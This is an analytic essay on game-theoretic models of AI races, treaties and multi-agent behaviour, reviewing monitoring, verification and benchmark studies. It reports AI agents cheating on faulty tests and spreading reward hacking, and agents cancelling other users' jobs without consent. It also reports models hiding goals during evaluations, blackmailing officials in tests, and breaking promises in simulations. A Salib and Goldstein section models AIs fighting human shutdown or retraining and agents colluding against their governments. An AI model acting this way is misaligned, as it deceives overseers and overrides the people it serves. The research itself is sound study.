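Rare stray moves barely change the governments' incentives. If the chance of a stray move, ε, is 1%, each government needs to care only slightly more about the future than it would without stray moves. Once ε is above about 36%, no weight on the future below 1 is enough to sustain the agreement. But even at 1%, the agreement breaks down in about the 50th round, although both governments wanted to keep it. That is about four years if a round lasts a month, or two days if it lasts an hour.

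The governments could make the agreement last longer by forgiving stray moves, perhaps after an explanation over the US-China incident channel. But a government could then order a breakout and blame its AI. One way to prevent this is to hold each government responsible for what its country's systems do, whether a person or an AI chose the move, and to impose a fixed penalty short of ending the agreement. A government would then gain nothing by pretending that a deliberate move was an accident, and it would have a reason to lower ε.

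Delegation models cover much of the problem if an AI system strays from its instructions roughly at random. They work less well if the system chooses when to stray. In the usual economic models, the principal uses pay and penalties to control the agent, and it isn't obvious what would count as either for an AI system.

### Seeing a move and answering it in time

Game-theory models of verification have one country watching another, but an AI developer may have trouble watching even its own systems. Before August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring focused on the models its staff used and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It didn't cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced much wider coverage and a two-week pause in some reinforcement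 learning.

Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they should pause the activity.

Stepping in within an hour may be fast enough to contain some dangers. If two agents make 48 moves a day between them, each makes only about one before people step in. But the flash crash was over in a quarter of an hour. And while a company takes an hour to stop its own model, a government would first have to learn of the incident, work out whether its rival had ordered it, and decide what to do.

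Gan's model can accommodate faster AI research, but deterrence then becomes much harder. If AI research agents cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to one, the monitoring rate needed to deter a breakout would rise from 0.032 findings a month to 0.383. The countries will accept at most 0.056, so monitoring would have to cost about a seventh as much as Gan assumes.

Automated monitoring might get closer to that than human inspectors could. OpenAI estimates that its system uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. The verification hardware in Plan A would be much cheaper, but it would check what the chips were doing, not what the agents running on them were doing. OpenAI's monitors can also read its models' reasoning and internal activity, which a company is unlikely to let a rival government do.

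Visibility also depends on whether anyone understands what the monitors collect. SIPRI notes that the methods behind today's agents are hard to observe and understand, and that the same input can produce different outputs. An inspector could rerun an agent's task and get a different result even if no one had cheated. Boulanin and colleagues also mention reports of two AI systems developing their own language, which people mostly couldn't understand.

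### Training compute as a measure of capability

Many treaty proposals regulate models by the compute used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, uses legal compute thresholds, but it explains that the company's own Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed its strictest security on a model called Astra because of evidence that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, not because of how much compute had gone into it.

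Training compute is an even less complete measure of capability for agents than for earlier AI systems, because what agents can do also depends on how long they run, how many there are and which tools they have. A site with 10,000 H100s does about 10²⁵ operations a month, and the 2025 draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A laboratory could do one run just below that limit every month and use the other nine tenths of the site's compute to run agents, some of them working on better ways to train AI. The draft forbids such research, but checking compliance with the training limit wouldn't reveal it.

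Inspectors can still count chips, since agents need them as much as training does. A treaty could limit the compute that developers spend on running agents for AI research, or cap the total number of chips. Either measure would cost companies more than a limit on training, because customers also want to run agents. Inspectors would also have to distinguish customers' agents from those doing AI research.

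The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which contradicts the assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it. A firm that races in secret therefore bears the risk earlier, which makes secret racing less attractive. But the firm may also profit earlier from its internal agents, so the length of secrecy that pacing can survive could increase or decrease.

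### What the agents are trying to achieve

Governments often misjudge one another's payoffs, but each can be expected to know its own. A developer can't be sure what goals its AI agents are pursuing. Boulanin and colleagues cite controlled tests in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail company officials while pursuing seemingly harmless business goals. A game-theoretic model that predicted Claude's actions from its assigned goals would have been wrong.

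Getting each agent's goals nearly right doesn't solve the problem either. Conitzer makes this point in a talk, also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, about two agents whose goals are very close to ours but slightly different. The traveller's dilemma, a well-known game, shows how badly this can go. Suppose each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 100 for how careful it will be, and the benefit to people equals the lower of the two numbers. Each agent wants almost exactly what people want, except that its training adds 2 points if it is less careful than the other agent and subtracts 2 if it is more careful.

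If both agents choose 100, each gets 100. But an agent that drops to 99 gets 99 + 2 = 101. The other then does better by dropping to 98, and so on until both choose 0, which is the only equilibrium. Each agent's goals are never more than 2 points away from people's, yet people end up with 0 out of a possible 100. This assumes that both agents follow the reasoning to the end, which real agents may not. Testing each agent by itself wouldn't reveal the problem, which supports SIPRI's case for testing agents from different laboratories together.

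A defender of the state models could reply that they already allow for misbehaving AI, since *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes the probability q that the winner loses control. Governments wouldn't need to know the AI's goals as long as they could estimate q. This is a good answer when AI fails as a bridge does, at a rate that engineers can measure and that doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching.

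Testing helps much less if the AI behaves differently when tested. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that models may hide unwanted goals during safety evaluations. Suppose tests put q at 5% when it is really 20%. With W = 1 and D = 9, each government thinks that building while the other pauses is worth 0.50, when it is actually worth −1.00. Both therefore build, believing they are in a prisoner's dilemma that costs each of them 0.45. They are actually in a stag hunt, where pausing together would have been an equilibrium, and each loses 1.80. Trust between Washington and Beijing would not correct their estimate of q.

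### An AI as one of the players

Salib and Goldstein model a game in which the players are humans and AIs whose goals partly conflict with human goals. The game covers only moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but are not certain to win a fight. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacks by humans include switching an AI off or retraining it, and attacks by AIs include anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals.

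| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law pushes people towards this result. An AI is its developer's property, and an AI that spends some of its time on its own goals wastes the developer's money, so the developer has a strong reason to replace it. The police and the courts would side with the developer. Threatening the AI with penalties adds nothing, because it already expects to lose everything if humans get their way. Penalties do little in a delegation model with this kind of agent for the same reason.

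A legal right not to be switched off might help a little. In their example, an AI with this right gets 1,500 for obeying rather than 1,000 for fighting, and humans get 3,500 for making the AI work rather than 3,000 for ignoring it. But the result is fragile. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is only 3,999 to divide, and no division gives the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000.

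Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could get by attacking, so both would rather keep trading.

More exchanges can't always make up for discounting the future, though Salib and Goldstein say they generally will. If the players value each exchange at w times the one before, the total payoff can never exceed 3/(1 − w), so it reaches 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, that means valuing next year at about 80% of this year, which is quite possible, but with one a month it means over 99%. The chance that trade will end also lowers w, for example if the AI may soon have no use for anything humans can offer.

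Trade also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium in which both sides attack. If one side attacks, the other still does better to attack, so the game becomes a stag hunt. When peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side should keep the peace only if it is more than 50% sure the other won't attack. When trade is worth 10,000, just over 17% is enough.

The most serious objection is that humanity isn't one player. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the simplification and point out that classic models of war also treat whole countries as single players. They add that the law coordinates millions of people who would otherwise act separately. This is a fair defence within one country, but an American court can't make a Chinese laboratory honour its contracts with an AI, so the remedy would itself need an international agreement.

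The number of human actors matters because any one of them can start the fight. If ten companies and governments can attack, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them hold back is 60%. With 20 of them it is 36%, which is too low for peace in the example where trade is worth 6,000. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that the company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefits, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

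Rivalry between states makes this worse in a way that neither kind of two-player model can show. A country that shuts down a useful but untrustworthy AI falls behind if its rival keeps a similar one running. Each government may therefore keep running an AI that it would have shut down if it had no rival, and an AI that can reason strategically could exploit this. A model of this situation would need at least three players: two governments and an AI whose behaviour depends on what both of them do.

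American lawmakers are working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. An AI with a kill switch that always worked would be what Salib and Goldstein call low-power, meaning people can reliably control it, so there would be no contest to model. The game would still apply if the switch worked only most of the time.

### Programs that can read each other

AI agents might also make agreements easier. A government can't prove what it intends to do, but a computer program's instructions are there for anyone with access to read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player of a single-round prisoner's dilemma hand over a program that will choose its move. The programs can read each other before choosing. Both players submit the same one:

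If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two programs match, so both cooperate and, with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching. This is an equilibrium with mutual cooperation in a game that has no second round, no outside enforcer and no trust. (LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) note that the trick itself is older than Tennenholtz's paper.)

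Tennenholtz also proves a much more general result. A player's threat point is the payoff it can secure even when all the others try to hold it down. Programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could produce that gives each player at least its threat point. Repeating an ordinary game has a similar effect, but with these programs a single round is enough.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, since one extra space in the text makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. In the simplest version, each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Each program's choice therefore depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both will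 cooperate. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists. A program of this kind never cooperates with one that defects.

None of this applies directly to today's AI. Tennenholtz's players agree on a programming language and run short programs on a shared computer that does exactly what the programs specify. A neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and nobody can read them and prove how the network will act. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools it receives later. Two laboratories could check that they were running exact copies of one model, but rivals want to use their own models, and showing a rival the numbers would amount to giving the model away.

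Governments fit the theory even less well. A government can publish one program and run another, overrule its AI, or lose an election. Each side would have to check that the program it had read was the one in charge and that the other side had no forbidden project elsewhere, which brings back all the problems of verification. Harack and colleagues propose a secure data centre, trusted by both countries, for checking training records. This is about as close as anyone has come to Tennenholtz's shared computer.

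The idea is more promising for small devices than for governments. Each country could install a simple controller in its data centres that lets the chips run only while the other country's controllers report that they are enforcing the same rule. The controller's program would be short enough for engineers on both sides to read and test. The controller would restrain only the chips that the countries had declared, but it would act on those faster than any government could.

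However, giving agents this ability to commit carries a danger. Tennenholtz's general result is about the players' own payoffs, so if the players are agents whose goals differ from their governments', reading each other's programs could help them cooperate against both governments. This is close to the collusion that Boulanin and colleagues fear.

### What to keep and what to change

| Earlier result | With AI agents | Reason |
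|---|---|---|
| Shared technical standards spread when matching pays | Survives | Developers still gain from a common protocol |
| Treaties need rewards or penalties to attract members | Survives | Governments still decide whether to join |
| Inspectors can find large sites and count chips | Survives | Agents need chips too |
| Repetition can sustain cooperation | New numbers | Stray moves make forgiveness necessary |
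| Monitoring can deter a breakout for a time | New numbers | Response windows may be much shorter |
| Firms can keep pace with safety | New numbers | Danger can begin before a model's release |
| Compute limits hold back capability | New numbers | Running agents counts as well as training |
| A high enough risk makes a mutual pause possible | New numbers if failures are random, otherwise a new model | An AI may behave well only under test |
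| Threats of sabotage deter an AI project | New model after a loss of control | The threatened government may no longer decide |

The state models fail most completely in the last row. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works by giving a government a reason to stop, but a government that has already lost control of the project can't comply with the threat. Bombing the data centre might still stop the AI. By then, though, both governments could want it stopped, and the country that owned the data centre would do better to ask for help than to defend it. Its decision to ask would depend on whether it expected its rival to help or to use the emergency to get ahead.

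## How AI agents behave when tested in these games

GT-HarmBench, which Cobben and colleagues released in February 2026, helps show whether AI models play the way equilibrium theory predicts. It contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on one of six simple games. They had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into stories, and kept the 85% it judged realistic and true to the intended game. Each of fifteen models then played a single round of every scenario against itself.

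The table shows how often four of the models, and all fifteen on average, reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Scenarios | All 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 54% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% | 20% |
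| Coordination, same preference | 180 | 80% | 91% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Coordination, different preferences | 141 | 47% | 68% | 40% | 57% | 50% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast almost always defected, which is the equilibrium strategy, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to a textbook player, since it usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and usually defected in the stag hunt, although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt.

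This result doesn't refute the theory, because Claude may care about the rival country as well as the one it is advising, and so be playing a different game. But it does mean a government can't use its own payoffs to predict what its AI adviser will recommend.

In the autonomous-weapons scenario described earlier, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. If each model advised one of the two countries, Claude's country would get its worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were six percentage points worse on average than when models played themselves, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

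### Wording and mediation

Small changes to the prompt affected the models' choices. When the stories also gave the payoffs as numbers, models played the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken 7.7 percentage points more often, and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less often. When given only the payoffs, without a story, models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the easier coordination games, shuffling the order of the options cut success by 10.5 points, so some of the apparent coordination came from picking the first option.

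Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that they could exchange messages, sign contracts, face penalties, receive payments or take private advice from a trusted mediator. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%, while contracts raised it by only three percentage points. However, the mediator existed only as a paragraph in the prompt, and a real one would have to earn the players' trust.

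In the game of chicken, contracts and messages made crashes more common. Both players crashed in 6% of games without them, 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models often went straight once they were told that the other side would swerve. If the AI race is a game of chicken, an assurance that one side will pause could likewise encourage its rival to keep going, though in a stag hunt it would encourage the rival to pause too.

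### Cheating that spreads

A country or company would run many agents, which would see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents behave in that situation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete.

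Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid then planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

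These results matter for the delegation model in the previous section, which gives each country's AI a fixed chance ε of straying from its orders. The agreement in that model needs a weight on the future of about 0.52 when ε is 2%, and no weight is high enough when ε is 44%. These numbers are only an illustration, because cheating on a coding test is not the same as breaking a treaty. But if ε depends on what other agents have got away with, testing one agent alone could badly underestimate it.

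Early warnings helped. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in a team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had. A government that finds an unauthorized action by its agents would therefore do well to correct the record quickly, before other agents take the action as permission.

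Cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

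### When nobody in the team is responsible

Teams of agents can also neglect safety without breaking any rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same jobs, with every agent running the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

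With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two less capable models. But on another task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Even for the same model, the result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of the result on the other.

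Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the recommender.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team simply chooses its safety level. In this experiment, the AI model and the stated goals stayed the same, but safety fell because of how the manager divided the work. A company could sincerely choose a high level of safety and fail to achieve it because it was badly organised, and a rival government might think it had acted in bad faith.

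Having the agents review one another's work or use a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Parties to an AI agreement could ask developers to do something similar, and inspectors could check whether they had. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to label what the agents did.

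### One agent for each user

The agents in those experiments worked towards shared goals, which rival countries don't have. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users share a limited resource. Across 77 scenarios and five models, they compared these teams with a single agent acting for everyone.

In the case most like an agreement on compute, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for using AI that is too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

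Inaction was a large part of the problem, although game theory suggests a scramble in which every agent takes too much. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Some models did behave aggressively. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. These takeovers usually went with better results for the group as a whole, perhaps because an agent was at least setting priorities.

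Agents also often acted before reading relevant messages. In scenarios about group orders and bookings, the agent that made the final booking had been sent one user's particular request in at least 94% of runs, but it had that message in view when it booked in only 47% to 67%. Blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. The US-China incident channel could fail in the same way if agents act before anyone reads the other side's messages.

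Models of two governments treat each country as if it had a coordinator. A country whose companies all run their own agents may behave more like one of these teams. Teams of four and eight agents did better than the coordinator when they were given a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but there is no such leader between countries. Paliskara and colleagues used AI to help write the scenarios and to judge whether agents had consented, and didn't check those judgements against people's.

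Copies of one model can also fail because they act too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could finish all eight jobs only by sending at least six requests to one resource and at least two to another. When all the agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the first resource and finished only six jobs. When the agents saw different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs.

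People may avoid this problem by differing from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. The randomising equilibrium in chicken assumes that each side chooses independently. Two governments advised by copies of the same model might both race, or both give way, much more often than that equilibrium predicts.

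### Diplomacy and nuclear crises

Simulations let researchers study promises and threats as well as single choices. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and then move in secret, so nothing forces them to keep a promise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are preliminary, based on eight games per model, and they count a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the broken promises may reflect incompetence rather than betrayal.

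In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could be different. Claude and GPT-5.2 kept to their announcements about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude reliably did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear.

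GPT-5.2 behaved roughly as the theory of repeated games predicts when players know which round is last. It was restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it escalated much further in the eight games with a deadline and won six. The deadlines also came with different stories, which may explain some of the change.

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which is a bad sign for deterrence by sabotage if governments come to rely on AI advice. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, but the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option and the simulation's rule for random accidents turned it into all-out war.

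*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests choices closer to a treaty decision. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, including 25 about whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM-4.7 refused in 72% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%, while ERNIE 4.5 cooperated in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Models that were cautious about using weapons were not always willing to limit them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven.

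Models often changed their answers when the same question was repeated. They gave the same answer all five times on 65% of arms control prompts, but on only 43% of prompts about escalation. Their answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of crisis answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

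In a small follow-up, the models could reject both "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". They did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. This is the most useful result for treaty design because conditional cooperation sustains agreements in repeated games, and the original question didn't offer it as an option.

Fujimoto and Benz point to a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and four other models tended to escalate. They argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between countries that relied on such models, because there is no way to verify that a model won't escalate. This overstates the problem for agreements that limit weapons, because inspectors count missiles and have never been able to verify a human leader's future decisions either. The argument is stronger for an agreement about how governments use AI in military decisions,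 because inspectors would have to verify the model's behaviour.

### How far to trust the tests

A software error can be mistaken for a model's strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked their earlier results from 1,855 games. They found that a limit on answer length had made some models return blank answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. One model's entire profile was invalid.

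Their corrected results also include a direct test of equilibrium. In the equilibrium they calculated for a bluffing game, players holding a low number bluff two thirds of the time. The models' rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A simple estimate of how often each model bluffs predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models they tried. Describing the game differently raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to about 65% but left Claude Haiku's unchanged.

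Models can also play a game without understanding what is happening in it. Pham and colleagues gave AI agents the same race between safe and unsafe development that people had played in the laboratory. Before interpreting the agents' choices, they checked whether the agents could recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate payoffs. An agent could recall the rules well but still do poorly at the other two tasks. If an agent doesn't know whether it is ahead, a safe move is weak evidence that it is being cautious.

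A model may recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer. That would explain why equilibrium play was so common when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories. They also searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that a model had detected the test and changed its behaviour, and found them in only 0.34% of cases. The low rate is reassuring about obvious cases, but a model can detect a test without its written reasoning showing it.

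A model's written answers may also differ from its actions. GT-HarmBench and the nuclear benchmark record what a model recommends when asked once. The experiments on cheating, teams and shared resources record what agents did with files and tools, so they are better evidence of how agents act, although their tasks have little to do with international politics.

All these results will age quickly. Two of the fifteen models in GT-HarmBench were no longer available when Cobben and colleagues repeated part of the test. It also isn't safe to extend a trend to newer models, because Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and how well it did for the group. In the team experiments, the most capable model had both the largest and the smallest gap.

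### Testing traits instead of games

Some researchers on cooperative AI think that more prisoner's dilemma experiments with current models will reveal little about advanced agents. In their view, the games are too simple, and the models are too sensitive to wording and may realise that they are being tested. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, and such cooperation could disappear as models improve. This last argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the models in Payne's simulation planned several moves ahead and used their reputations to deceive.

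These researchers would measure each trait that leads to cooperation or conflict in many settings. The traits include whether an agent keeps a commitment that now works against its interests, whether it can tell who is trustworthy, whether it uses threats, and whether it punishes those who break a rule. The researchers would then study how each trait affects interactions between agents, and check their predictions in full simulations.

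Some of these traits are already parameters in the models of the AI race. The weight w in a repeated game is how much an agent values later rewards, and the enmity e in *Racing to the Precipice* is close to whether it minds others doing well. Measuring these traits would let researchers put an agent's own values into a model instead of assuming that it shares its government's. The researchers admit that the approach depends on choosing the right traits. An agent's traits may also change depending on the agents around it, as happened when Vaid's agents saw a teammate cheat, so researchers would have to test agents in groups as well as alone.
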